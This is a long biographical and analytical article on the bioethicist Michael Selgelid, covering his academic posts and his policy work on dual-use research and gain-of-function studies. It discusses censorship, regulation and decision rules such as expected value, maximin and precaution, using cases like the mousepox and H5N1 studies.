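# Michael Selgelid: career and work of a bioethicist of dual-use research and infectious disease

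## Education, university posts and editorial work

Michael Selgelid is an American-born philosopher and bioethicist who works mainly on infectious disease and on research that could do harm as well as good. He came to Australia via Germany and South Africa, spent about six years at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and directed the Monash Bioethics Centre in Melbourne from February 2012 until about 2020. During these years he also advised the Australian and US governments and the World Health Organization (WHO), and two of his longest papers grew out of government commissions.

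Dual-use research produces results that can serve both good and harmful purposes. For example, a study of how a virus spreads may help people plan vaccination campaigns, but it may also help people who want to start an outbreak. In a 2016 interview, Monash University's *Global Bioethics*, Selgelid counted gain-of-function research as dual-use research. Gain-of-function research is research that makes a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or that scientists expect to do so.

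Biosafety protects against accidental infection or release from a laboratory, while biosecurity protects against the deliberate misuse of pathogens or of knowledge about them. One experiment can raise both concerns, since a technician may catch the pathogen and a hostile reader may learn something from the published paper. The distinction recurs in Selgelid's writing, for instance in Selgelid (2016), *Gain-of-function research*, the journal version of a white paper he wrote for the US government. Selgelid also ran a WHO Collaborating Centre at ANU and then another at Monash. These centres are institutions that the World Health Organization designates, for a limited term, to carry out agreed work for it.

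### From engineering to bioethics

Selgelid earned a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering at Duke University and then a doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, according to his ANU Press profile, *Michael J. Selgelid*. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who has written on biology and on the place of science in a democratic society, supervised his doctorate. While finishing it, Selgelid held a research fellowship at the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, Germany.

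His early work was about genetics. In 2001 he published an article on "eugenic abortion", moral uncertainty and social consequences in *Monash Bioethics Review*, the journal he would later help to edit. A Spanish article on the same theme followed in 2004, in a list of his publications at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. (He had spent some time at the University of Murcia, in Spain.)

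By 2003 he was at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He held appointments in the philosophy department and in the bioethics division of the School of Clinical Medicine, according to Carnegie Council's *Michael Selgelid*, a speaker biography from his ANU years. He also began to publish on infectious disease. He wrote on smallpox in 2003, and in 2004 he reviewed two books on AIDS, one of them about the economics of the epidemic in South Africa. Johannesburg may have prompted this change of subject, which the timing supports but doesn't prove. In 2004 he was also a finalist for the Mark S. Ehrenreich Prize in Healthcare Ethics Research.

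In 2005 he was Sesquicentenary Lecturer in Bioethics at the University of Sydney in Australia. The post spanned the Centre for Values, Ethics and the Law in Medicine and the university's unit for the history and philosophy of science. He coordinated the proposal and development of a new postgraduate program in bioethics. In *Ethics and Infectious Disease* (Selgelid, 2005), he argued that bioethicists had paid too little attention to infectious disease, and offered historical and sociological explanations for the neglect. Part of his case was that these diseases most heavily burden poor people in developing countries, so a field concerned with justice ought to be concerned with them. In 2006 he, Margaret Battin and Charles Smith edited a book with the same title.

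He has kept up the complaint. A chapter of 2023 that PhilPeople lists presents tuberculosis as "arguably the most important neglected topic in bioethics".

### The Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics

Selgelid moved to Canberra in 2006 as a senior research fellow at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE). He stayed affiliated with Sydney as an honorary lecturer.

CAPPE was a research centre that several universities shared. It began work in 2000 with funding from the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine, under a scheme for "special research centres". Initially, Charles Sturt University was the host and the University of Melbourne its partner. ANU joined in August 2003, as Charles Sturt University announced in *Leading philosopher attracted back to Australia* (2003). Seumas Miller was the director at the time.

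The centre sought to join "rigorous philosophical thinking with policy input, community discussion, and professional aims", according to ANU Press' *Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE)*. In 2003, for example, it had just won a contract to develop an ethics and fraud training program for Australian Taxation Office staff. ANU Press also called it the world's largest concentration of applied philosophers.

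This work would have suited Selgelid, who has said he prefers policy questions to purely theoretical ones. He and Miller wrote a report on dual-use research in biology for Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He became deputy director of the National Centre for Biosecurity, also at ANU, and head of the university's WHO Collaborating Centre for Bioethics.

In his more theoretical work from Canberra, he examined whether promoting public health can justify infringing individual rights, a question he also discussed in a 2009 Carnegie Council podcast. That year he argued in the journal *Public Health Ethics* for what he calls moderate pluralism, the view that utility, liberty and equality are independent values and that none has absolute priority over the others. On this view, neither the number of lives saved nor an appeal to liberty is enough by itself to settle whether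 a health authority may confine an infectious patient.

Selgelid edited *Infectious Disease Ethics: Limiting Liberty in Contexts of Contagion*, published in January 2011, with Angela McLean, Nimalan Arinaminpathy and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. The mix of editors was unusual for a book on ethics, since McLean and Arinaminpathy both worked in Oxford's zoology department.

CAPPE continued for some years after Selgelid left. Suzanne Uniacke directed it at Charles Sturt University from July 2013 until December 2016, according to the university's *Suzanne Uniacke*.

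### Director at Monash

Selgelid went on to lead a centre much older than CAPPE. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, founded it in 1980 as the Centre for Human Bioethics, Australia's first research centre in the field. Singer and his colleague Helga Kuhse built its reputation with practical, secular work on the beginning and end of life, according to Monash University's *About Us*. Doctors at Monash were then pioneering in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), and the centre produced some of the first published work on the ethics of IVF and embryo research. Singer and Kuhse also attacked the idea that the sanctity of human life should decide medical questions. In 1989 the centre set up one of the world's first master's degrees in bioethics.

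Justin Oakley, an early graduate of that degree, later directed the centre for 13 years. In February 2012 he stepped down to spend more time on research, staying on as deputy director, and Selgelid took over. According to Monash University's *New Centre Director*, Selgelid's first significant act in the role was to organise a lunch in Oakley's honour. Selgelid kept a part-time appointment in ANU's School of Philosophy in Canberra and, for the time being, the directorship of the WHO Collaborating Centre there.

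February 2012 is a better date than 2011 for the start of his directorship, since it comes from Monash, the university that appointed him. Some biographical accounts put his move there in 2011, and he could have arrived a little before he took charge of the centre. He could not have arrived much earlier, because the publisher of *Infectious Disease Ethics* still listed him at CAPPE in January 2011.

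The most visible change under Selgelid was the renaming of the Centre for Human Bioethics as the Monash Bioethics Centre, most likely between August 2014 and 2016. A trade-press report from August 2014, *Monash University Now a WHO Collaborating Centre for Bioethics* (Smith, 2014), still used the old name, and Monash referred to it as the former name in the 2016 interview. Monash's notice of the 2012 handover already has the new name, but that is probably a later edit.

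Smith reported the centre's designation as a WHO Collaborating Centre, with Selgelid as its director. The master's degree expanded into a two-year full-time course in June 2014.

It is harder to say how far he changed what the centre studied. Singer and Kuhse had built its reputation on questions about embryos and dying patients, which were far from Selgelid's subjects, and the WHO designation gave infectious disease an official place there. But the centre also kept up its older interests. The month Selgelid became director, it appointed Catherine Mills, a specialist in the ethics of reproduction, as a senior lecturer, according to Monash University's *Welcome to Dr Catherine Mills*.

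Mills also succeeded him as director. Monash University lists her term as 2020 to 2022, so Selgelid's ended in about 2020, after some eight years. John Gardner is the director now. Some older profiles still give Selgelid the post. ANU Press introduces him as director of the Centre for Human Bioethics, and a publisher's description on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln does the same, using the centre's newer name.

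The date he left the university is less certain. He still gave the Monash Bioethics Centre as his address in August 2020, in Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*, which discusses research in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. At some point after that, his author page at the university's online magazine (Monash Lens, *Michael Selgelid*) was changed to call him a "Former Professor", but the change is undated. The label must have been added after the last of his three articles there appeared in July 2019, when he still held the chair.

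Two other listings suggest that Selgelid left Monash later. PhilPeople lists him as regular faculty there, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* listed him there in April 2024. Neither is strong evidence, since directories and lists of board members often go unrevised for years after people move. His departure can safely be dated only to between 2020 and 2026. He has continued to publish. *Ethics of Infectious Disease Control*, a chapter he wrote with Jamrozik, appeared in the *International Encyclopedia of Public Health* in 2025. Oxford's catalogue entry for the chapter gives no affiliation for him, and no current university post is on public record.

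### Journals and book series

For much of this time Selgelid also held editorial posts, including that of co-editor of *Monash Bioethics Review*. His own centre had produced the journal since 1981, at first as *Bioethics News*, and it is the oldest peer-reviewed bioethics journal in Australia. It favours philosophical argument that draws on evidence and bears on policy, but also accepts empirical studies that make an ethical point. Papers can be up to 13,000 words long, a generous limit for the field that suits the long policy analyses Selgelid tends to write.

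Oakley, who preceded Selgelid as director, and Zeb Jamrozik, Selgelid's frequent co-author, now edit Monash Bioethics Review. Jamrozik studied medicine and philosophy, completed Monash's master's degree in bioethics, and worked on human challenge studies and drug resistance at the Collaborating Centre.

Selgelid was also an associate editor of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, a British journal that covers the ethics of medicine and health care. In 2012 the journal published online an article by Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?", which caused a public outcry. Selgelid's publications include an introduction in the journal's May 2013 issue that starts from that controversy. By April 2024 he was an ordinary member of the journal's editorial board and no longer an associate editor.

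Earlier, in 2007, he joined the editorial board of *Public Health Ethics*, the journal that published his case for moderate pluralism, according to Monash University's *Public Health Ethics (Journal)*. He has also been an associate editor of *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*, a post Monash University lists without dates.

Selgelid has edited the book series *Public Health Ethics Analysis* for the academic publisher Springer since 2010, according to Monash University's *Springer (Publisher)*. Public health ethics concerns what governments and health workers may do for the health of whole populations, whereas most older medical ethics dealt with a doctor and a patient. Springer's *About this book series* describes the series as the first on that subject. The series gives priority to topics that others have neglected, including tuberculosis, malaria, diarrhoeal disease, drug resistance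 and bioterrorism. Selgelid had complained of much the same neglect in his 2005 article, and the series reflects his own interests more plainly than his other editorial work does.

The volumes cover a fairly wide range of subjects, including climate change and health, public health surveillance, and the use of stories in public health ethics. Selgelid and Jamrozik edited one themselves, *Ethics and Drug Resistance* (2020), which is free to read. The series was still active in 2024, when it published *Research Ethics in Epidemics and Pandemics* (Saenz, Muthuswamy and colleagues, 2024), which collects real cases from the COVID-19 pandemic for researchers, ethics reviewers and regulators to work through.

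He edited a second series, *Practical Ethics and Public Policy*, for ANU Press, which also published CAPPE's books. Those books covered electronic surveillance and personal data, professional standards in information technology, and how educating scientists might help prevent biological weapons. Another was *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), which Selgelid edited with Brian Rappert.

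Selgelid served on the board of the International Association of Bioethics and on the scientific committee of the Brocher Foundation in Geneva, where he had held several research fellowships. He also sat on the ethics review board of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

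## The Australian report on dual-use research and the books that followed

In 2006, the year Selgelid joined CAPPE, the centre took on a consultation for the National Security Science and Technology Unit, part of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Selgelid and Seumas Miller wrote the report and published it the next year as a 58-page article, *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007). They then published a book with the same title and described this history in its opening pages (Miller and Selgelid, 2008).

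Miller, a philosopher, was CAPPE's founding director and ran it until 2007. He has written on social institutions, police ethics and terrorism, according to the notes on contributors in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013). The article doesn't identify who wrote which part, but each author's other work offers clues. Miller may have written the long defence of academic freedom, since he had published on academic autonomy in 2000. Selgelid had written on smallpox, and he may have contributed the claim that scientists lack secret information they would need to judge security risks, since the article cites two of his papers for it.

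### Why the dilemma is ethical

A dual-use dilemma is the ethical problem of whether to do, publish or restrict dual-use research when either choice may cause harm. Miller and Selgelid's recurring example is an Australian study of the mousepox virus. The scientists altered the virus in the hope of controlling mouse plagues by making mice infertile. Unexpectedly, it killed even vaccinated and naturally resistant mice. They published the result in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001. Critics feared that someone might try something similar with smallpox, a related virus for which there was then no known treatment.

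The mousepox scientists meant no harm, but they faced a dilemma because other people might misuse their work. Miller and Selgelid therefore distinguish a study's original users from its "secondary users". They also separate the distinction between good and harmful purposes from the one between civilian and military purposes. A drug company that spread a disease to sell the cure would be doing harm without any military purpose, while an army might study a pathogen only to protect people from it.

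The argument starts from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and freedom of inquiry are both good in themselves. That presumption does not extend to research intended for using or stockpiling biological weapons, which the authors assume is wrong because such weapons inevitably hit civilians. On this view, the Soviet weapons programme posed no dilemma, because its purpose made it wrong.

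Defensive work is harder to judge. Between 1997 and 2000, a secret US project built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, reportedly using stand-ins for real pathogens. Some government lawyers thought this was lawful if the purpose was defensive, while other officials argued that building a bomb was unlawful whatever its purpose. Miller and Selgelid point out that outsiders can rarely verify a purpose. A large stockpile may reveal an offensive programme, but even small amounts of a biological agent can be dangerous.

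They list eleven kinds of "experiments of concern" to identify research that needs scrutiny. Seven come from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council and include work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. The other four include any experiment with smallpox and attempts to revive pathogens from the past. An experiment on the list may still be permissible, but someone has to decide whether it is.

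### Who has to judge the danger

Miller and Selgelid offer a rough measure of danger, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. If a study had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed a million people, its danger would be 1,000 expected deaths. Somebody would then have to weigh that danger against the study's likely benefits.

No single profession can make this calculation. In the mousepox case, virologists could best judge whether the result would apply to smallpox, security experts whether terrorists could obtain the virus, and public health experts the likely toll of an attack. The authors also warn against trusting the numbers too much. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a project on mouse fertility would raise fears about smallpox, and terrorists change their plans in response to what governments do.

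The duties are spread just as widely. According to the abstract of the 2008 book, scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for misuse is great. Editors have to consider what they print, and companies that make genetic material to order should report requests for the most dangerous sequences. Governments are ultimately responsible for their citizens' safety, so they can't rely solely on scientists' goodwill.

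Miller and Selgelid think some dilemmas can be resolved without giving anything up. They recommend looking for a third option that avoids the choice, an approach they call "designing-in ethics". For example, a journal might publish a finding in a form that readers can't replicate, while scientists with security clearance check the full version.

### Five ways to regulate research

The last part of the article compares five systems of regulation, from full autonomy for scientists to full government control.

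| System | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides on publication | What is compulsory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the individual scientist | Each researcher | Researchers and editors | Nothing new | Rejected |
| Institutional control | Biosafety committees at universities; companies and government centres for their own work | Researchers and editors at universities; elsewhere the institution | Physical safety and security | Rejected |
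| Institutional and governmental control | As above | As above | Also licences for laboratories, training and staff vetting | Left open |
| Independent authority | Committees, with the authority able to overrule them | The same | Physical security, licences, training and vetting | Left open |
| Government control | Government, perhaps through committees | Government | Physical security, licences, training and vetting | Rejected |

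Miller and Selgelid reject full autonomy because scientists have sometimes behaved badly when left to themselves, and because even good scientists are seldom security experts. Institutional control would be better, but without licences or compulsory training it would leave dangerous materials too easy to obtain. They object to full government control because officials tend to overvalue security and extend their own powers, and because secret research might lead other countries to suspect a weapons programme.

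That leaves two systems, and the report doesn't choose between them. The main difference is who makes the final decision on publication. In the mixed system, researchers and editors would keep that power, but career pressure would still push them towards publishing, and they still wouldn't have the secret information they need. An independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists could correct for both problems. But it would cost money, and scientists might avoid important fields if their finished work could be banned from publication. The report calls for more detailed designs of both systems.

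In his other writing, Selgelid leans towards the independent authority. In *A Tale of Two Studies* (Selgelid, 2007), he argued that some research should not be published, that scientists are in no position to know which, and that government alone can't be trusted to strike the balance either. An independent body is the obvious remedy for both problems, and he explicitly endorsed independent regulators in 2022.

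### When censorship is justified

Miller and Selgelid treat freedom of inquiry as a human right that people exercise by reasoning together and that universities exist partly to protect. But the right to life can override freedom of inquiry, in their view. They also doubt the common claim that science needs complete openness to advance, since nuclear physics and industrial research have both progressed despite considerable secrecy. They concede that this evidence is weak, because science might have advanced faster with less secrecy.

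Their clearest example is a hypothetical scientist who discovers a simple way to give a microbe the worst features of smallpox, so that it spreads easily, often kills and has no treatment. They argue that the prudent response is to withhold the finding until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, and meanwhile to tell only the people who can develop one. They say it would be "frankly, indefensible" to publish when the expected harm is far greater than the good.

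Something like this happened in 2014, when scientists reported a new form of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin and agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They released it in 2015, after an existing antitoxin proved effective. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) use the case to show that a restriction can be temporary.

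Miller and Selgelid's position on the mousepox paper is less clear-cut. They put the research in their "first tier", whose results someone could apply directly to a harmful purpose, and say that such findings may need to be censored or published in a limited form. But they never say outright that the journal should have withheld the paper. Ian Ramshaw, one of the scientists who did the research, has argued that censorship comes too late because so much dangerous information is already in print. Miller and Selgelid reply that the next discovery may be more dangerous than anything published so far, and that would-be attackers may not notice findings in old journals.

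Moderate pluralism, which gives no absolute priority to utility, liberty or equality, offers a more general basis for this balancing. Selgelid set it out with public health measures in mind in *A Moderate Pluralist Approach to Public Health Ethics and Policy Making* (Selgelid, 2009), so applying it to mousepox takes some extrapolation. The scientists' freedom to publish would count as liberty, and protection from an attack would fall mostly under utility.

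The theory would then favour the least restrictive effective measure. If leaving out some details were enough, that would be better than suppressing the whole paper. Selgelid also suggested that richer countries might sometimes improve global health through redistributive taxation instead of coercive measures such as social distancing. By analogy, a government might pay for better vaccines before resorting to censorship. Equality matters too, because an epidemic would probably do most damage in countries with weak health systems.

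Selgelid prefers to ask how far a restriction is appropriate, not simply whether it is right or wrong. In the mousepox case, the answer would depend heavily on how likely smallpox was to reach people who would misuse it. But moderate pluralism doesn't specify how much utility would justify a given loss of liberty, or the reverse, and he concedes that the usual principle of proportionality doesn't settle when one outweighs the other, so two moderate pluralists could still disagree about the mousepox paper.

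By 2022 Selgelid had come to think it was unsafe to let regulators do this kind of weighing at their own discretion. Evans and colleagues accept that governments may censor some research, but they worry that crude cost-benefit reasoning would justify far too much censorship. Authoritarian governments also defend censorship by pointing to the dangers of speech. Even honest regulators face skewed incentives, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely credit them for a cure that came from research they allowed. Scientists who can't predict a regulator's decision may avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

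They propose several safeguards, mostly borrowed from the theory of free speech. Regulators should be independent of politicians who face elections. The more intrusive a restriction, the stricter the test it should have to pass. The strictest test would require that a restriction serve a compelling social interest, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and be the least restrictive way to achieve it.

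The philosopher Thomas Scanlon offered another test, asking which restrictions free and equal citizens could reasonably refuse. They could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions but refuse one on revolutionary pamphlets, because it would let the government decide which opinions they may hear. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict instructions for causing a pandemic but couldn't suppress climate research it found inconvenient.

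Scanlon's test is better at excluding bad reasons for censorship than at settling hard cases. Participants in the mousepox debate all agreed that vaccine-resistant smallpox would be a catastrophe, but they disagreed about how much the paper raised the chance of one, which the test gives no way to estimate.

Controls may also fail in practice because scientists can post results online, rivals abroad may publish first, and private laboratories often escape rules that apply only to publicly funded work. Evans and colleagues reply that even partial control would be worthwhile if the possible harm were large enough, but they leave the regulation of private research unresolved.

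### Bringing ethicists into the debate

Selgelid also complained in the WHO's *Bulletin* that scientists and security experts dominated the debate, while ethicists had said little (Selgelid, 2009, *Governance of dual-use research*). He had made a similar complaint about infectious disease in 2005. He found the silence on dual-use research ironic, since bioethicists had written a great deal about both genetics and research ethics. Even a standard history of the human genome project, which had a chapter called "Genes and the Bomb", never discussed biological weapons.

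In the United States, he noted, scientists and editors decided whether to publish. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed a 2005 study that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and voted unanimously for publication. The editor of *Science* then wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Selgelid doubted that this voluntary system was wise, partly because scientists are likely to favour science over security. He also saw a problem with government control, because security officials are likely to favour security over science.

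Selgelid's stronger point is that the disputed questions were partly ethical. Expertise in virology or intelligence work doesn't determine how much risk to accept for the sake of knowledge, because that is a question about values. But he didn't show that ethicists are free of bias or that they would have decided the influenza case better.

He helped supply some of the missing work. In January 2010 he and Brian Rappert held a workshop at ANU on promoting dual-use ethics, with money from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. It led to the 2013 volume, whose 20 chapters apply ideas such as just-war theory and the precautionary principle to dual-use research, on subjects from nanotechnology to crop diseases. Miller wrote on collective responsibility. Nicholas Evans, who was finishing or had just finished a dissertation on the censorship of dual-use research, compared biology with nuclear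 science.

Another chapter covers the WHO's project on responsible life science research. Emmanuelle Tuerlings, who had led the project in Geneva, wrote the chapter with Andreas Reis of the WHO's ethics department. Selgelid appears to have written the ethics section of the project's guidance. If so, the WHO had responded quite directly to his call for more ethical input.

Rappert and Selgelid approached the subject differently. In his introduction, Selgelid presents ethics as the discipline that deals with responsibilities, harms, benefits and conflicts of value, and therefore as the discipline missing from the debate. Rappert, who headed the sociology and philosophy department at the University of Exeter, studies how people make choices about security technologies when they are uncertain or disagree. He called his concluding chapter "Ethics as …", an unfinished title that suggests he saw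 the role of ethics as a question in its own right, while Selgelid mainly wanted more ethics in the debate.

### Objections and later use

Evans both criticized this work and co-wrote with Selgelid. He took much the same view of censorship in *Great Expectations* (Evans, 2013), arguing that appeals to scientific freedom weren't enough to defeat the case for partly censoring two bird flu studies, which were the subject of an early controversy over gain-of-function research.

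In *Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015), he objected that Miller and Selgelid's book measures danger by multiplying probability by harm, which leaves out the people and institutions that turn a discovery into a benefit or a weapon. Before a study of a virus can save anyone, companies have to make a vaccine, regulators have to approve it and nurses have to give it to patients. If one of these steps fails, the benefit may never arrive. Security has a social side too, because it depends partly on making sure that attackers fail. A government that looks only at publication will therefore overlook other ways to reduce the danger, such as better disease surveillance or safety lessons in schools.

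This is a fair criticism of the formula, but less so of the book as a whole. Miller and Selgelid had themselves called the measure crude, and much of their argument is about how to design institutions. Evans credits them with that idea and offers his account as a supplement. The 2022 paper, which Evans and Selgelid wrote with Robert Simpson, also discusses institutions at length.

A broader objection is that the phrase "dual-use dilemma" suggests a conflict only between science and security, when many other values are at stake. Some philosophers would prefer to treat it as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the best mix of all these values. Selgelid took up the idea in a two-page commentary, *Biodefense and dual-use research* (Selgelid, 2013), whose subtitle pairs "the optimisation problem" with "the value of security". His pluralism already allows for several values, so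 the disagreement may be partly about emphasis.

The original definition has remained in use despite these objections. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) quotes the opening of the 2007 article as typical of how people framed dual use at the time. *Consent and its discontents* (2025) applies the definition to the health data in UK Biobank, a very different case from the mousepox research.

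Later writers have also used this work to think about AI. A 2023 paper on AI text generation, for example, draws on the 2013 volume. Selgelid himself appears to have published nothing on AI.

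## The ethics white paper for the US government on gain-of-function research

Selgelid's second large government commission, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent. Scientists usually do it to learn how a virus might start a pandemic, in the hope of better vaccines or earlier warning. Selgelid noted that the debate covered accidents as well as misuse, and that the risk of an accident may be easier to estimate than the plans of terrorists.

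The term "gain of function" covers more than the controversial research. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, point out that a microbe altered to make human insulin has also gained a function. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found about 20,100 papers with the phrase in their titles or abstracts, of which only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work.

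### The funding pause and the commission

The dispute began with two studies of H5N1 bird flu, by teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Both produced strains that could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. NSABB first recommended publishing the studies without the detailed methods, then recommended publishing revised versions in full, and the papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work from January 2012 to February 2013.

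In 2014, reports emerged of safety lapses involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza viruses and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government told laboratories with existing grants to stop and asked privately funded ones to do the same.

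NSABB had to recommend what should replace the pause. The company Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits for the board, and NIH asked Selgelid to cover the ethics. His task was to review the literature on the ethics of this research, identify existing frameworks for making decisions about it, and propose a framework that the board could use. He reported to NSABB in September 2015 and January 2016, and took part in a National Academies of Sciences symposium that March, as he told Monash University. The paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 8 August 2016.

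Selgelid found that ethicists had written little about gain-of-function research either. Scientists had argued mostly about the size of the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing this research had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, which might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier took his own laboratory's precautions into account and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

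The benefits were just as controversial. Critics doubted that results in ferrets would hold for humans. Imperiale and Casadevall replied that this would also be a reason to doubt the risks. Selgelid had questioned the benefits earlier, arguing that companies were unlikely to make or stockpile vaccines against a flu strain that had not yet emerged in nature.

### Why risk-benefit assessment is not enough

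Selgelid welcomed Gryphon's assessment but doubted that it could determine what the government should do. Nobody can list everything a terrorist might try, let alone put a probability on it. Gryphon also lacked the data to quantify some benefits, such as help in developing vaccines and treatments. Officials might therefore have to compare an estimate of lives lost with a verbal description of lives that might be saved.

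Even with perfect estimates of the risks and benefits, officials would still have to decide how to value the outcomes. A vaccine matters because it protects people's health. Scientific knowledge may matter for its own sake or only for its uses, and no experiment can establish which. Officials also have to decide how much weight to give future benefits against present risks, and whether a loss should count more than an equal gain. These are ethical questions, so risk assessors have no special authority to answer them.

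### Expected value, maximin and precaution

The best-known rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected utility. For each option, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Miller and Selgelid used the same reasoning in their rough measure of danger.

Selgelid tests the rule on a hypothetical case. If the government blocks an H5N1 study, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. If the study goes ahead, it may lead to control measures that cut the toll of such a pandemic to 40 million. But an accident or attack might also release a strain worse than any nature would have produced, with a 0.06% chance of killing 2.5 billion people. When he adds up all the possibilities, allowing the study results in 9.66 million expected deaths,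 so the rule favours it.

He doubts that this is obviously right, and compares it to a bet on one roll of a die. A six costs you $100,000 and any other number wins you $20,001. You'd gain 83 cents on average, but almost nobody would take the bet unless they could easily afford to lose $100,000.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rules out the die roll, and it rules out the H5N1 study because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. Many people think it suits cases where the probabilities are unknown. Selgelid finds it too cautious as a general rule, because it would rule out an enormously promising study whose worst case was very unlikely and only slightly worse than the worst case of doing nothing.

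The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The weak version in the Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. This version would allow much risky research, with safeguards. The strongest version forbids any action that might cause serious harm, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it contradicts itself. For example, refusing a study might also cause serious harm if the study would have helped stop a pandemic.

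Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes that are sufficiently likely. Anyone applying it must decide how likely that is and how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If funding a study and refusing to fund it both carry risks that meet those thresholds, even this version leads to contradictory recommendations.

Selgelid thinks expected utility and maximin are both legitimate aims, and he gives some weight even to maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome, as people do when they buy a lottery ticket. Maximin may deserve more weight when the stakes are high, and expected utility when people can take the same gamble many times. This view resembles his moderate pluralism about values. Because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, he argues that policy in a democracy should reflect the public's attitude to risk.

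### Eight principles, each a matter of degree

The first principle in Selgelid's framework is the research imperative. The riskier a study is, the more important its question should be, because only a strong reason could justify exposing the public to extraordinary danger. Under the principle of proportionality, the study should also be likely to answer that question and to produce benefits that outweigh the risks.

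Minimisation of risks means looking for safer research that would be equally beneficial, and taking reasonable precautions if there is none. Selgelid compares this with the rule in public health ethics that authorities shouldn't confine people when a milder measure would work as well. Exposing people to danger without their consent arguably restricts their liberty too. Manageability concerns what would happen if something went wrong. It depends partly on controls outside the laboratory, so the same experiment may be more acceptable in a better-prepared world.

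Justice matters because a pandemic would hit countries with weak health systems hardest, and they may also benefit least from the research. Countries that fund it should therefore protect vulnerable people, share the benefits and compensate anyone harmed. To satisfy the principle of democracy, Selgelid proposes public deliberation as a form of community consent, since nobody can obtain consent from every person at risk. He suggests that NSABB could also serve as a public forum, but warns that reviewing individual proposals in public might spread dangerous information.

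The remaining principles are evidence and international engagement. All the other judgements depend on facts about accidents, benefits and public attitudes, so governments should pay for research on these and monitor the work they fund. Because a pathogen can cross borders, it also matters whether other countries accept gain-of-function research.

Selgelid treats all eight principles as matters of degree, not as conditions a study must meet. He sees no clear point at which a question becomes important enough or a risk manageable enough, and our confidence about either also varies. A study that does poorly on one principle may make up for it on another. A pass-or-fail test would also hide the difference between a study that is barely acceptable and one that scientists have a duty to do.

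Selgelid revises a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in the same way. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. In his version, Selgelid says others may override the right "to the degree that" this condition is met, because science benefits some people more than others and a strict rule might forbid too much of it.

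Because of this flexibility, the framework gives clear answers only at the extremes, as Selgelid admits. An official has to approve or reject a grant, but the framework doesn't specify where to draw the line in intermediate cases.

### An invented proposal

The following case and its numbers are invented. A laboratory wants a grant to find out whether an animal flu virus could adapt to spread between people. Without the study, there is a 2% chance of a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The study would lead to a vaccine that cut this toll to 6 million, but it would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that killed 200 million. A safer study, using a weakened strain, would cut the natural toll to 6.5 million and could not start a pandemic.

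| Option | Expected deaths, natural pandemic | Expected deaths, accident | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund neither study | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Fund the risky study | 120,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 | 200 million |
| Fund the safer study | 130,000 | 0 | 130,000 | 6.5 million |

If nobody has yet thought of the safer study, expected value favours the risky one, which would save an expected 60,000 lives, while maximin favours refusing it. Sunstein's kind of precaution could allow or stop the study, depending on the likelihood threshold. If a catastrophe means 100 million deaths, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would allow the study and one of 1 in 100,000 would stop it.

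The expected-value verdict is also sensitive to the chance of an accident. It reverses if that chance is greater than 1 in 2,500, and the actual estimates by Lipsitch and Fouchier were very far apart.

Once the safer study is available, it is the better choice under both expected value and maximin. It is probably also the better choice under Selgelid's framework, though less decisively than one might expect. The risky study addresses an important question, but its worst accident would be hard to manage, and its acceptability would also depend on who got the vaccine and whether the public and other countries had a say. However, the principle of minimisation favours safer research that is *equally* beneficial, and the safer study is slightly less beneficial because it would save fewer people in a natural pandemic.

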